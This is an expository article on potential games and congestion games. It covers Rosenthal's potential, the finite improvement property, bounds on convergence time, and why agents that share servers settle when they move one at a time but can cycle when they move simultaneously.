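# Potential games and shared resources: when asynchronous agents settle and when they cycle

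## What a potential game is and what the finite improvement property promises

A potential game is a game in which a single function of all the players' choices, called the potential, rises whenever one player gains by changing only its own choice. Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley named the class and worked out its basic theory in *Potential Games* (1996), but Robert Rosenthal had already used such a function in 1973 for players who share resources. If the players have finitely many choices, a potential game has the finite improvement property (FIP), which means that players who change their choices one at a time, each for its own gain, must stop after finitely many moves. They stop where no player can gain by moving alone.

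Software agents that share servers, bandwidth, tools or rate limits are in a similar position. Each agent chooses what suits it, its choice affects the others, and they usually have no common clock to coordinate when they act. If their game has the FIP, they are guaranteed to settle as long as they move one at a time and each sees the current state of play when it moves. The guarantee no longer holds if several agents move at once or act on old readings of the load, even though the game is the same.

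### Profiles, payoffs and potentials

Suppose there are n agents, and each has a set of choices, such as the servers it can use. A strategy profile lists one choice for every agent. Agent i's payoff uᵢ(s) measures how well it does at profile s. If the natural measure is a cost, such as waiting time, the payoff is minus the cost. A better response is a change of choice that raises an agent's own payoff while the other agents' choices stay fixed, and a best response is the change that raises it most. A profile is a pure Nash equilibrium, or equilibrium for short, if no agent has a better response. An improvement path is a sequence of profiles in which exactly one agent changes its choice at each step and strictly gains by doing so. A game has the finite improvement property (FIP) if every improvement path is finite.

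Monderer and Shapley distinguish several kinds of potential, some stricter than others. Let s and t be two profiles that differ only in agent i's choice. A function P on the profiles is

- an exact potential if uᵢ(t) − uᵢ(s) = P(t) − P(s), so that P changes by exactly the mover's gain;
- a weighted potential if uᵢ(t) − uᵢ(s) = wᵢ(P(t) − P(s)), where each agent has a fixed positive weight wᵢ;
- an ordinal potential if uᵢ(t) > uᵢ(s) exactly when P(t) > P(s);
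- a generalised ordinal potential if P(t) > P(s) whenever uᵢ(t) > uᵢ(s), with no demand in the other direction.

Each definition is looser than the one above it. Their example of an exact potential is a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two agents each defect or cooperate. Each cell below gives agent 1's payoff, agent 2's payoff and the potential.

| | Agent 2 defects | Agent 2 cooperates |
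|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 defects | 1, 1 (P = 4) | 9, 0 (P = 3) |
| Agent 1 cooperates | 0, 9 (P = 3) | 6, 6 (P = 0) |

Suppose agent 2 cooperates and agent 1 switches from cooperating to defecting. Agent 1's payoff rises from 6 to 9, and P rises from 0 to 3. If agent 2 defects, the same switch raises agent 1's payoff from 0 to 1 and P from 3 to 4. In both cases the payoff and P rise by the same amount, and because the game is symmetric, the same is true when agent 2 switches. P is highest at mutual defection, the only equilibrium, where each agent gets 1, and lowest at mutual cooperation, where each gets 6. A higher potential therefore doesn't mean a better outcome for the group. Agents that raise P with every switch are sure to stop, but they may stop at an outcome that is bad for all of them.

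Whether a potential is exact depends on the units of the payoffs. Multiplying agent 2's payoffs by ten doesn't change its behaviour, but P no longer matches its gains, and the game now has only a weighted potential, with w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 10. An ordinal potential remains valid under any change to the payoffs that preserves each agent's ranking of the profiles.

### Why improvement has to stop

In a finite game with an ordinal potential P, each step of an improvement path benefits the agent who moves, so P rises. Because P rises at every step, no profile appears twice. There are only finitely many profiles, so the path must end, and it can end only at an equilibrium, where no agent has a better response.

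The argument requires only that P rise whenever a mover gains, so a generalised ordinal potential is enough. *DIANOIA* (2026), a paper on multi-agent reasoning, includes a version of this result as a supporting lemma, which states that best-response dynamics in a finite potential game reach an equilibrium in finitely many steps. The lemma does not state that players must move one at a time, although its proof depends on this condition.

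A finite improvement path can still be long. Ten agents choosing among three servers have 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible profiles, and the argument alone shows only that a path visits at most that many.

Monderer and Shapley also proved the converse: every finite game with the FIP has a generalised ordinal potential. Igal Milchtaich's *Potentials and Weak Potentials in Acyclic and Weakly Acyclic Games* gives a short constructive proof. For each profile s, let P(s) be minus the length of the longest improvement path starting at s. A longest path exists because the game is finite and no path loops. If some agent gains by moving from s to t, then putting s in front of the longest path from t gives a longer path from s, so P(t) > P(s). Milchtaich's *Congestion Games with Player-Specific Payoff Functions* (1996) uses a different generalised ordinal potential, the number of profiles from which some improvement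 path leads to s. A profitable move from s to t raises this count because every profile that leads to s also leads to t, and so does s itself.

But a game can have the FIP without an ordinal potential. Monderer and Shapley show this with a game in which agent 1 picks the row and agent 2 picks the column. The P in each cell is minus the length of the longest improvement path starting at that cell.

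| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 1, 0 (P = −3) | 2, 0 (P = 0) |
| Bottom | 2, 0 (P = −2) | 0, 1 (P = −1) |

From top left, agent 1 gains by moving down, agent 2 then gains by moving right, and agent 1 gains by moving back up. Play stops after these three moves because nobody can gain by moving from top right. But the game has no ordinal potential. Agent 2 gets 0 in both top cells, so an ordinal potential would have to be equal in the two, yet it would also have to rise with each of the three moves from top left to top right. *A potentialization algorithm for games with applications to multi-agent learning* (2026) starts from the general rule that a game has an ordinal potential if and only if it has no weak improvement cycle, which is a loop of moves in which every mover at least breaks even and some mover gains.

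### A test for an exact potential

We can test whether a game has an exact potential without guessing P. Suppose two agents each have two choices, and everyone else's choices stay fixed. Agent i switches, then agent j switches, then i switches back, then j switches back. Monderer and Shapley proved that the game has an exact potential if and only if the mover's gains over the four steps, counting losses as negative, sum to zero for every such loop.

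In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, starting from mutual defection, the gains are −1, −3, +3 and +1, which sum to zero. Multiplying agent 2's payoffs by ten changes the gains to −1, −30, +3 and +10, which sum to −18. In the game with no ordinal potential, the gains are +1, +1, +2 and 0, which sum to 4.

For the first half of the proof, suppose P exists. Each gain is then a change in P, so the gains cancel when play returns to its starting point. For the second half, suppose the gains around every four-step loop sum to zero. Then swapping two consecutive moves by different agents doesn't change the total gain along a path. We can therefore reorder any closed path, however long, so that agent 1 makes all its moves first, then agent 2, and so on. Each agent now starts and ends at the same choice while the others' choices stay fixed, so its gains cancel. The total gain between two profiles is therefore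 the same along every path, and we can define the potential of a profile as the total gain along any path to it from some fixed profile.

Rearranging the sum shows that the condition requires agent j's switch to change agent i's gain from switching by exactly as much as agent i's switch changes agent j's. This symmetry holds when agents add equally to a server's load and are equally affected by it, but it may fail when their needs or request sizes differ.

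### What the guarantee assumes

The proof that improvement stops is short, and each of its conditions does some work.

- Every agent has finitely many choices. The computer scientists Krzysztof Apt and Sunil Simon (Apt and Simon (2012), in *A Classification of Weakly Acyclic Games*) describe a game in which only one agent has a real choice: it picks a number between 0 and 1, and that number is its payoff. It can go from 0 to 1/2 to 3/4 to 7/8 and so on, gaining every time and never stopping.
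- Payoffs stay fixed. When a server slows down or new jobs arrive, the agents are in a new game, and a climb up the old potential may count for nothing.
- One agent moves at a time. The link between P and the mover's gain holds only while the others stand still. When two agents move together, each may lose by a change that would have paid had the other stayed, and P can fall.
- The mover has a correct view of the current profile. A switch that would have paid a minute ago may be a loss now.
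- Agents move only for a strict gain. In the game with no ordinal potential, agent 2 can drift from top right to top left at no cost, and three more profitable moves then bring play back to top right, over and over. An ordinal potential prevents this, since a costless move leaves it level. Agents may still wander among equally good choices, but they cannot undo their progress.

An agent with something to gain must also eventually get to move, but the order of moves is otherwise unrestricted. *Best-response dynamics, playing sequences, and convergence to equilibrium in random games* (Heinrich, Jang and colleagues, 2021) notes that in a potential game the order may affect the route to equilibrium but not whether play gets there.

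### Three meanings of "asynchronous"

The guarantee holds for any order of moves, so it can apply to agents without a common clock, but it covers only the narrowest meaning of "asynchronous".

Game theorists often use "asynchronous" to mean that players move one at a time. *Game connectivity and adaptive dynamics in many-action games* (Johnston, Savery and colleagues, 2026) discusses asynchronous best-response dynamics in which one player, drawn at random from all the players, moves at each step. In a finite game with the finite improvement property (FIP), this kind of play settles.

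In distributed computing, "asynchronous" has a broader meaning. In *Dynamics at the Boundary of Game Theory and Distributed Computing*, Jaggard, Schapira and colleagues (2015) let a schedule activate any subset of the agents at each step, including all or none. The schedule must only be fair, meaning that it activates every agent infinitely often. Agents activated in the same step all respond to the same profile. The FIP does not cover these simultaneous moves, and Jaggard and colleagues prove that play under such schedules can go on forever in any game with unique best responses and at least two equilibria, whether or not it is a potential game. *Resource Allocation Game on Social Networks* (2018) shows the difference in a model where neighbours in a network propose frequencies to one another. Their best responses always converge if they take turns, but if they all respond at once, they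 can return to their opening proposals after two rounds.

Stale information can also keep a move from raising the potential, even if no two agents ever move together. In the model of Jaggard and colleagues, everyone sees every new action immediately. But an agent choosing a server may have only a load figure from a few seconds ago, so it may be responding to a profile that no longer exists.

A designer who wants agents to move at the same time needs stronger assumptions. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Systems via Pressure Fields and Temporal Decay*, Rodriguez (2026) has language-model agents repair different regions of a shared piece of work, such as a timetable. The potential is the total "pressure", a score for the remaining faults, and it falls as the agents make progress, whereas the potentials above rise. Several patches go in at each step, so to guarantee convergence, Rodriguez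 requires simultaneous patches to touch separate regions and limits their spillover. If a patch can raise the pressure of any other region by as much as ε, it must lower its own region's pressure by more than (n − 1)ε, where n is the number of regions.

In the meeting-scheduling experiments, ε was zero because the score counted double bookings only within each two-hour block. Each block's score was therefore independent of the others, and simultaneous repairs could not interfere with each other. Agents that queue for the same server are not separated in this way, because each one's move changes the others' waiting times.

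### When a game lacks the property

A finite game without the FIP has at least one improvement cycle. An endless path through finitely many profiles must visit some profile twice, and the moves between the two visits form a loop in which every mover gains. That sounds worse than it sometimes is, because agents may be able to leave the loop. Game theorists therefore work with a chain of properties, each of which implies the next:

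1. the FIP: every improvement path is finite;
2. the finite best-reply property: every improvement path made up of best responses is finite;
3. weak acyclicity: from every profile, some path of best responses leads to an equilibrium;
4. an equilibrium exists.

None of the implications runs backwards, and small two-agent games are enough to show it. Apt and Simon separate the FIP from the finite best-reply property with this one:

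| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 2 |
| Bottom | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |

The cells under Left and Centre form an improvement cycle. Starting from (Top, Left), agent 2 moves to Centre, agent 1 moves to Bottom, agent 2 returns to Left, and agent 1 returns to Top. But Centre is only agent 2's second-best reply to Top. If agent 2 always takes its best reply, it picks Right instead, and play ends there.

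Another of their games is weakly acyclic but lacks the finite best-reply property:

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Bottom | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |

Best responses cycle here, from top left to bottom left, bottom centre, top centre and back to top left. But at top centre, agent 2 has two equally good replies. Left restarts the cycle, while Right leads to an equilibrium.

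For the last link, Fabrikant, Jaggard and Schapira (2011), in *On the Structure of Weakly Acyclic Games*, use matching pennies, a game in which one agent wants to match and the other to differ, and add a third option, X:

| | H | T | X |
|---|---|---|---|
| H | 2, 0 | 0, 2 | 0, 0 |
| T | 0, 2 | 2, 0 | 0, 0 |
| X | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 3, 3 |

The game has an equilibrium at (X, X), which is the best outcome for both agents. But agents that start in one of the four cells of H and T and play best responses never reach it. They can leave those cells only if agent 1, at (H, T), switches to X for a payoff of 1 when T would give it 2. Fabrikant and colleagues allow such second-best moves in their main definition of weak acyclicity, so the game is weakly acyclic under that looser definition. If the payoff of 1 were 0 instead, the agents could not leave the four cells even with second-best moves.

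A cycle is avoidable if some sequence of moves that the agents are willing to make leads from it to an equilibrium; otherwise it is unavoidable. Fabrikant and colleagues point out that if a game is not weakly acyclic, play from at least one starting profile must oscillate for ever. They also report a result by Vahab Mirrokni and Alexander Skopalik that deciding whether a game with a compact description is weakly acyclic is PSPACE-complete, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist.

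When a game has avoidable cycles, the order of moves can determine whether the agents settle, whereas under the FIP they settle in any order. Heinrich and colleagues give an example with three agents and a single equilibrium. If the agents take turns in a fixed rotation, they can cycle through the same four profiles forever, but if they move in a random order, they eventually reach the equilibrium.

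When agents value shared resources differently, their best responses can cycle, but Milchtaich explains why choosing the moves at random still leads to an equilibrium with probability one. Suppose that at every step each available best-response move has a chance of at least ε of being the next one, and that an equilibrium is never more than L such moves away. Then any run of L moves reaches an equilibrium with probability at least ε^L, and the chance of not having reached one after mL moves is at most (1 − ε^L)^m, which shrinks to zero as m grows. This bound may shrink slowly. With ε = 0.1 and L = 4, it falls below one half only after about 28,000 moves.

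Heinrich and colleagues studied games with randomly drawn payoffs. Among games with more than two players and at least one equilibrium, the share in which best responses reach an equilibrium tends to 1 as the games grow if players move in random order, but to 0 if they move in a fixed rotation. Johnston and colleagues reach a matching conclusion about the structure of games that have at least one equilibrium and in which no player is ever indifferent between two of its choices. As these games grow, those without best-response cycles become vanishingly rare, and weakly acyclic ones become very common. In two-player games, however, the weakly acyclic share under best responses goes to zero as the number of choices grows.

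So large games with random payoffs usually lack the FIP, but agents often still settle if they move one at a time in random order. Payoffs in games over shared resources are more structured, since a crowded server is crowded for everyone on it. That structure can give the game a potential, which a random game would almost never have.

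## Identical agents choosing among interchangeable servers

Suppose all agents send requests of the same size, any server can handle them, and the wait at a server depends only on how many agents use it. This is the simplest kind of congestion game. Rosenthal found a potential for all congestion games, so every finite one has the finite improvement property (FIP). Agents that need only one server each also settle quickly.

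### Congestion games and Rosenthal's potential

A congestion game consists of

- n agents and a finite set of m resources, such as servers;
- for each agent, a list of the sets of resources it may choose;
- for each resource r, a cost cᵣ(k) that every user of r pays when r has k users.

An agent's cost is the sum of the costs of the resources in its chosen set, and its payoff is the negative of that sum. Servers may differ in speed, and some agents may lack access to some servers. But all users of a server must have the same cost, which may depend only on the number of users. If every agent chooses exactly one resource, the game is a singleton congestion game.

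Let nᵣ(s) be the number of agents that use resource r at profile s. Rosenthal's potential is

Φ(s) = Σᵣ [cᵣ(1) + cᵣ(2) + … + cᵣ(nᵣ(s))].

For each server, we add the cost per user it would have with one user, with two users, and so on up to its current number. Φ is the total of these sums over all servers. When an agent leaves a server with k users, that server's sum loses its last term, c(k), which was the agent's cost there. When the agent joins a server with j users, that server's sum gains the term c(j + 1), which is the agent's new cost. Φ therefore changes by exactly as much as the agent's cost does, so −Φ is an exact potential, and Φ falls whenever an agent gains by moving.

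The same holds when agents use several resources at once. Fabrikant, Papadimitriou and Talwar (2004) give a short proof in *The Complexity of Pure Nash Equilibria*. Suppose the agents join one by one, and we record the cost each agent faces on arrival. The recorded costs add up to Φ whatever the order, so we can treat the agent that moves as the last to join. Its recorded cost is then its actual cost, and its move leaves the other agents' recorded costs unchanged.

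The mover also changes other agents' costs, but Φ does not include these changes. Fabrikant, Papadimitriou and Talwar note that Φ has no natural interpretation as social welfare.

### Six agents and three servers

Suppose six agents all start on server 1. With k users, the wait is k seconds on server 1, 2k seconds on server 2 and 3k seconds on server 3.

| Agents on servers 1, 2, 3 | Waits in seconds | Φ | Sum of all agents' waits |
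|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 0, 0 | 6, –, – | 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6 = 21 | 36 |
| 5, 1, 0 | 5, 2, – | 15 + 2 = 17 | 27 |
| 4, 1, 1 | 4, 2, 3 | 10 + 2 + 3 = 15 | 21 |

The first agent to move goes to server 2, which cuts its wait from 6 seconds to 2 and lowers Φ by 4. The next goes to server 3, which cuts its wait from 5 seconds to 3 and lowers Φ by 2. Play then stops because no agent can shorten its wait by moving. An agent on server 1, for example, waits 4 seconds and would wait 4 on server 2 or 6 on server 3.

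The second mover could instead go to server 2, cutting its wait from 5 to 4. An agent from either server 1 or server 2 would then gain by moving to the empty server 3. Play ends at 3, 2, 1 if that agent comes from server 1, and at 4, 1, 1 if it comes from server 2. Φ is 15 at both.

If waits never fall as servers fill up, and every agent can use every server, then every equilibrium has the lowest possible Φ. Each server can be treated as a stack of places, where the kth place has a wait of c(k). At an equilibrium, no agent waits longer than it would in the next free place on any other server, so the n agents occupy the n places with the shortest waits. Here the shortest waits are 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4 and 4, and the six agents take all of these places except one of the 4s. Sbabou, Smaoui and Ziad (2010) give a formula for all the equilibria of games of this kind and prove, without using a potential,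 that one exists.

If the servers are equally fast, the agents spread out evenly. *A Framework for Exploring Social Interactions in Multiagent Decision-Making for Two-Queue Systems* (Gaspard and Leonard, 2026) shows that two identical queues are in equilibrium whenever their lengths differ by at most one. If the cost strictly rises with length, there are no other equilibria.

### Every exact potential game is a congestion game

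Monderer and Shapley proved that every finite game with an exact potential is isomorphic to a congestion game. That is, we can relabel each agent's choices as sets of resources, and assign costs to those resources, so that all payoffs stay the same.

The Prisoner's Dilemma from the previous section shows why. Subtracting P from agent 1's payoff leaves −3 when agent 2 defects and 6 when agent 2 cooperates, whatever agent 1 does. In every exact potential game, an agent's switch changes its payoff and P by the same amount, so the difference between them can depend only on the other agents' choices.

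One way to build the congestion game is to make separate resources for the two parts.

- For P, create one resource for each profile. An agent that makes a certain choice uses the resources of all the profiles that contain this choice. Only the current profile's resource then has all n agents on it. It pays each of them P at full load, and nothing at lower loads.
- For agent i's remainder, create one resource for each combination of the other agents' choices. Agent i always uses it, and each other agent uses it unless its own choice matches the combination. Agent i is therefore alone on it exactly when the others play that combination. A lone user receives the remainder, and users who share the resource receive nothing.

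The construction needs eight resources for the Prisoner's Dilemma and 3⁶ + 6 × 3⁵ = 2,187 for six agents who each choose among three servers, although the original game has only three. The invented resources also don't behave much like servers, since some of them benefit their users only when every agent uses them.

So we can infer little about the physical design of a system from the theorem. It doesn't imply that agents who share resources have a potential. To show that they do, we must check that costs depend only on the number of users, or apply the four-step loop test from the previous section.

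The theorem also covers only exact potentials. Fabrikant, Papadimitriou and Talwar give the example of a party affiliation game, in which each agent joins one of two parties and wants to be with its friends and apart from its enemies. Each friendship or enmity is equally strong on both sides. An agent's payoff is 1 if its relationships on balance favor its party, −1 if they favor the other party, and 0 if they cancel out. An agent who gains by switching always goes from −1 to 1, but the sum that serves as the potential rises by an amount that depends on the strength of the agent's relationships. The game is not a congestion game, but it has the FIP.

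### How many moves it takes when each agent uses one server

The FIP guarantees that play stops, but not how soon. Φ alone gives a poor bound because a move may lower it by only a tiny amount. *Fast and Compact* (Ieong, McGrew and colleagues, 2005) replaces each cost with its rank. The cost table has nm entries, one for each server and number of users, so the ranks run from 1 to at most nm. An agent using a single server compares only one entry with another, so ranking doesn't change which moves benefit it. The potential computed from ranks is a whole number no greater than n × nm, and each move lowers it by at least 1, so play stops after at most n²m moves.

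For six agents and three servers, the bound is 108 moves, but the example above took only two. The bound holds for any sequence of better responses, even if costs sometimes fall with use, as when a supplier has economies of scale.

Ieong and colleagues also construct a game in which every sequence of best responses from a certain starting point takes on the order of nm or n² moves, whichever is smaller. They conjecture that best responses never take more than on the order of nm moves. They also simulated play on a random cost table with 12 agents and 6 resources, trying all 6,188 starting distributions of the agents and three rules for who moves next. Play always stopped after far fewer than nm = 72 moves, though they acknowledge that random tables may not be typical of real ones.

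The bound is tighter when servers are identical. In *Convergence Time to Nash Equilibrium in Load Balancing*, Even-Dar, Kesselman and Mansour show that n jobs on identical machines settle within n moves if the largest job that would benefit from moving always goes next and picks its best machine. When all jobs are the same size, every job counts as the largest, so the bound holds for any order of moves.

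### Agents that need bundles of resources

An agent may need several resources at once, such as a server, a database connection and a licence for a tool. Rosenthal's potential still exists, but the argument from ranks fails. Suppose an agent can use either one resource that costs 10 or two that cost 3 and 4. The agent prefers the pair, which costs 7 in total. But if the costs 3, 4 and 10 are replaced by their ranks 1, 2 and 3, both options total 3, so the ranks don't preserve the agent's preference.

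Settling can then take extremely long, even with only one agent. Ieong and colleagues consider an agent that may use any subset of its resources, which cost 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. It starts with all of them and could drop them all in a single best response. But if it always makes the smallest possible improvement, its total cost falls by 1 per move, as in a binary countdown. With 20 resources, this takes 1,048,575 moves.

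Best responses avoid this problem for some kinds of bundle. *On the Impact of Combinatorial Structure on Congestion Games* (Ackermann, Röglin and Vöcking, 2006) shows that they stop after at most n²md moves, where d is the size of the largest bundle, if each agent's allowed bundles form a matroid. This means that for any two allowed bundles X and Y, the agent can swap any resource that is in X but not in Y for some resource that is in Y but not in X, and still hold an allowed bundle. "Any two of these five servers" satisfies this condition, but "either the large server or both small ones" does not.

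Ackermann and colleagues also prove that no weaker condition on the individual agents' bundles is enough. They first discard any bundle that contains another permitted bundle, since no agent would want it when delays are non-negative. Whenever the condition fails, some agent can face a choice between resource a alone and resources b and c together. They connect such agents into a binary counter. A group of agents represents each bit, and a higher bit resets the lower ones as it switches on. The agents count from zero to the highest number before they stop. Each move can at least halve the mover's delay, so telling agents to ignore small gains would not shorten the count.

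A different order of moves might have ended that game sooner, but Fabrikant, Papadimitriou and Talwar show that some congestion games have starting profiles from which every improvement path to an equilibrium is exponentially long.

They also prove that finding an equilibrium of a general congestion game is PLS-complete. PLS (polynomial local search) covers problems that ask for a solution that no small change can improve. Each such problem has fast algorithms to find a starting solution, to compute a solution's score, and either to find a better neighbouring solution or to confirm that none exists. In a congestion game, the solutions are profiles, the score is Φ, and two profiles are neighbours if they differ in one agent's choice. Each improvement is easy to find, but reaching an equilibrium may take exponentially many of them. A problem in PLS is PLS-complete if a fast algorithm for it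 would yield one for every problem in PLS. Researchers suspect that no such algorithm exists.

Ackermann and colleagues give a simpler proof of this hardness, which shows that it arises even in games with little structure. Each agent chooses between a private resource with a fixed delay and a bundle of shared resources, each available to only one other agent. A shared resource has no delay for a lone user and a delay of some amount w for each of two users. The private resource's delay is half the sum of the w's in the agent's bundle. The game can be drawn as a graph whose points are the agents, with a link of weight w between each pair that might share a resource. An equilibrium splits the points into two groups, according to which option each agent chose, so that moving one point across cannot increase the total weight of the links between the groups. Finding such a split was already known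 to be PLS-complete.

A central planner can sometimes find an equilibrium much faster than the agents can. Fabrikant, Papadimitriou and Talwar show that if all agents choose routes between the same two points in a network, and delays never fall as traffic rises, a planner can compute an equilibrium in polynomial time by minimising Φ directly. Ackermann and colleagues show that some games in this class have starting profiles from which every sequence of best responses to an equilibrium is exponentially long.

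Even approximate equilibria are hard to find in general. In *Inapproximability of pure Nash equilibria*, Skopalik and Vöcking prove that finding a profile in which no agent can cut its cost by more than a given factor is PLS-complete. But the total cost may become acceptable long before the agents stop moving. In *Fast Convergence to Nearly Optimal Solutions in Potential Games*, Awerbuch, Azar and colleagues let agents move only if they save more than a fixed fraction of their cost. They assume that every agent regularly gets a chance to move, and that one extra user can multiply a resource's delay by at most a constant. After a polynomial number of moves, the ratio of the total cost to the optimum is close to or below the worst-case ratio for equilibria. This guarantee doesn't extend to ordinary best responses, where agents also move for tiny gains.

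### How good the resting point is

When the three servers hold 4, 1 and 1 agents, the six agents in the example wait 21 seconds in total. With 3, 2 and 1, they would wait 20 seconds, the lowest possible total. An agent could achieve this by moving from server 1 to server 2, but its own wait would stay at 4 seconds, so it has no reason to move.

The loss can be larger. Suppose ten agents share two servers. Server A always takes 10 seconds, and server B takes k seconds when it has k users. If all ten are on B, each waits 10 seconds and none gains by leaving, so the total wait stays at 100 seconds. If five of them moved to A, they would still wait 10 seconds each, but the five on B would wait only 5, and the total would fall to 75. An agent that leaves B shortens the wait for everyone who stays, but not its own.

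With arbitrary cost functions, the loss has no constant bound. Ieong and colleagues report games in which best responses lead to an equilibrium that costs on the order of nm times the optimum, unless the agents start at a good one. They also give a polynomial-time algorithm that finds the cheapest equilibrium of a singleton game. An operator could start the agents at that equilibrium, and they would have no reason to leave.

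Much of this does not arise when servers are identical and requests are equal. If waits rise with load, the agents spread out evenly, which also makes the longest wait as short as possible.

### Arrivals, departures and new servers

The bounds above assume a fixed set of agents. Gaspard and Leonard, for example, let agents leave the two queues in their model after service but allow no new agents to enter. In practice agents arrive and leave, and each change starts a new game from the state where the old one stopped.

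When each agent uses one server, the agents recover quickly from an arrival. Suppose again that waits never fall with load and that every agent can use every server. If a newcomer picks the server where it will wait least, nobody else needs to move. In the example, a seventh agent would join server 2 and wait 4 seconds, and play would remain at rest. Φ would rise from 15 to 19, but this is harmless because no existing agent would have undone its progress.

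A departure opens a place with a short wait. If the agent with the longest wait takes it, play stops after one move. Otherwise, a short chain of moves may follow. Suppose the agent on server 2 leaves when play is at 4, 1, 1. The agent on server 3 may move to server 2, and an agent from server 1 may then move to server 3. Each move opens a place with a longer wait than the last, so no server loses an agent twice, and the chain has at most m − 1 moves. The agents can therefore settle between departures if they usually have time for m − 1 moves. If departures come faster than that, the agents may never settle, although each of the games they pass through has the FIP.

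Changes to the servers can move more agents at once. Belikovetsky and Tamir, in *Load Rebalancing Games in Dynamic Systems with Migration Costs*, study jobs on identical machines when an operator adds or removs some of the machines. A job takes a fixed amount longer on any machine other than its original one, for example because the new machine must repeat some preparation. This is no longer a congestion game, because the same job adds more load to some machines than to others. But play still stops, because each beneficial move lowers the list of machine loads, sorted from highest to lowest and compared at the first entry that changes.

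The migration cost can make the equilibrium worse. Suppose jobs of any sizes are in equilibrium on two machines, and the operator adds four more machines. If migration is free, the highest load at the new equilibrium is at most 2 − 2/7, or about 1.71, times the lowest achievable. With a migration cost, Belikovetsky and Tamir's bound is 3.5 times the lowest achievable when jobs move by improvement steps.

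A change of task has similar effects. An agent that switches from short queries to long documents changes its request size, and one that starts to need a second tool changes its list of choices. The agents must then settle again, and the new game may not be a congestion game.

### Which pools of AI agents fit the model

Suppose several AI agents send queries to a few copies of the same model, or run tests on a few shared machines. Rosenthal's potential applies if each agent's delay depends only on the number of agents using its server.

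- The requests must be of equal size. If one agent submits a page and another a whole archive, a count of agents no longer measures the load.
- The agents must measure delay in the same way. One may be in more of a hurry than another, since both still prefer the shorter wait and so make the same moves. But if one cares about speed and another about price or accuracy, they may rank the same two servers differently.
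- No agent may have priority. Otherwise two users of the same server can face different waits.
- The server must divide its capacity evenly among current users, or return all their results together. In a first-come, first-served queue, the agent at the front waits less than the one at the back, so the number of users doesn't determine the wait.

Even-Dar and colleagues show that a game with equal jobs still has an exact potential when the servers differ in speed, even if each job can run only on certain servers.

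The agents must also take turns and see the current loads. In Even-Dar and colleagues' model, every job knows the full state of the system, and a central controller lets one job move at a time. The controller doesn't choose where the job goes, so it can be as simple as a lock that an agent must hold while it checks the loads and switches.

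## Agents that change servers at the same moment

If a lock lets only one agent move at a time, the guarantee of the finite improvement property (FIP) still holds. Without a lock, several agents can read the same loads and act on them at the same time, and play can then cycle even in the simplest potential game.

### Two agents and two servers

Suppose two agents share two equal servers, A and B, and each waits 1 second for every agent on its server, including itself. Both start on A, where they wait 2 seconds. Each would wait only 1 second on B if the other stayed on A, so B is the best response for both. If they move in the same step, both end up on B and still wait 2 seconds. A is now the best response for both, so they move back, and they keep switching for as long as they move at the same time.

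| Who moves from A | Choices afterwards | Waits in seconds | Φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| nobody | A, A | 2, 2 | 3 |
| agent 1 | B, A | 1, 1 | 2 |
| both | B, B | 2, 2 | 3 |

This is a congestion game, so −Φ is an exact potential. Both agents act at every step and know the true loads, and each moves only when moving would benefit it if the other stayed put. The game has two equilibria, (A, B) and (B, A), and the agents would reach one of them if either moved alone.

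The proof that improvement must stop, also given in *Distributed control and game design* (2019), starts from the claim that the potential improves at every step. That claim fails when both agents move at once. We can see why by applying the two moves one after the other. Agent 1 cuts its wait from 2 seconds to 1, and Φ falls from 3 to 2. Agent 2 chose its move when A had two users, but it now has A to itself and leaves it for an occupied server. Its wait rises from 1 second to 2, and Φ returns to 3.

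Larger pools can behave in the same way. In the previous section's example of six agents and three servers, all six start on server 1 and wait 6 seconds. If they all act at once, they all go to server 2. Each expected to wait 2 seconds there but waits 12, and Φ doubles from 21 to 42. Server 1 is now empty, so they all return to it, and the cycle repeats without anyone using server 3.

### The non-convergence theorem

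The theorem of Jaggard and colleagues from the first section applies to any game with unique best responses and two or more equilibria. Pools of identical agents usually have several equilibria, because if all agents can use all servers and an equilibrium uses more than one server, swapping two agents on different servers gives another equilibrium.

The general form of the theorem also covers other rules of behaviour. As before, a schedule is fair if it activates every agent infinitely often. The agents' rules must meet two conditions.

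- A rule has bounded recall if it uses only the last k profiles, for some fixed k, and possibly the number of the current step.
- A rule is self-independent if it ignores the agent's own past and present choices.

All agents are assumed to follow deterministic, self-independent rules with bounded recall. If play can settle at two or more different profiles under fair schedules, then it never settles for some starting point and some fair schedule.

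Unique best responses meet both conditions, since they depend only on what the other agents are doing now. If an agent breaks ties between equally good servers by staying where it is, its rule depends on its own current choice and so isn't self-independent. A fixed order of preference among tied servers avoids this.

### How the proof works

The proof is simpler for best responses because they depend only on the current profile. We call a profile committed to b if every fair schedule leads from it to b, and uncommitted if it is not committed to any profile.

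1. If two committed profiles differ only in one agent's choice, they are committed to the same end. Let the schedule activate that agent alone. It ignores its own current choice, so it makes the same new choice in both cases. The two profiles are now identical, and so is everything that follows.

2. At least one profile is uncommitted. Suppose instead that all of them were committed. We can turn any profile into any other by changing one agent's choice at a time, and none of these changes would alter the end. All profiles would then lead to the same end, which is impossible because each of the two equilibria leads only to itself. In the two-server game, (A, A) is one change away from both equilibria, so it is uncommitted.

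3. From an uncommitted profile, the schedule can activate any chosen agent i, perhaps after some steps without it, and still arrive at an uncommitted profile. Suppose this were impossible, so that any step that includes i commits play to some end.
   - Compare the groups containing i that could act now. Adding one more agent to a group changes at most that agent's choice, so all these groups commit play to the same end, b.
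   - Now suppose a group without i acts first. The resulting profile differs, in i's choice alone, from the one that would have followed had i joined in, and that one is committed to b. If i acts next, alone, it makes the same choice from either profile, so play is again committed to b. The same then holds for any larger group that includes i.
   - We can repeat this argument for as long as i waits. A fair schedule must activate i eventually, so every fair schedule leads to b. The profile we started from was therefore committed, which is a contradiction.

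4. The schedule can now go through the agents in order, over and over, activating each one in such a way that play ends up at an uncommitted profile. This schedule is fair, and play never reaches a committed profile.

5. Such play cannot settle. If it came to rest somewhere, the schedule would in time activate every agent there, and each would choose to stay. The profile would then be an equilibrium, and an equilibrium with unique best responses is committed to itself.

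In the two-server game, the schedule can simply activate both agents at every step.

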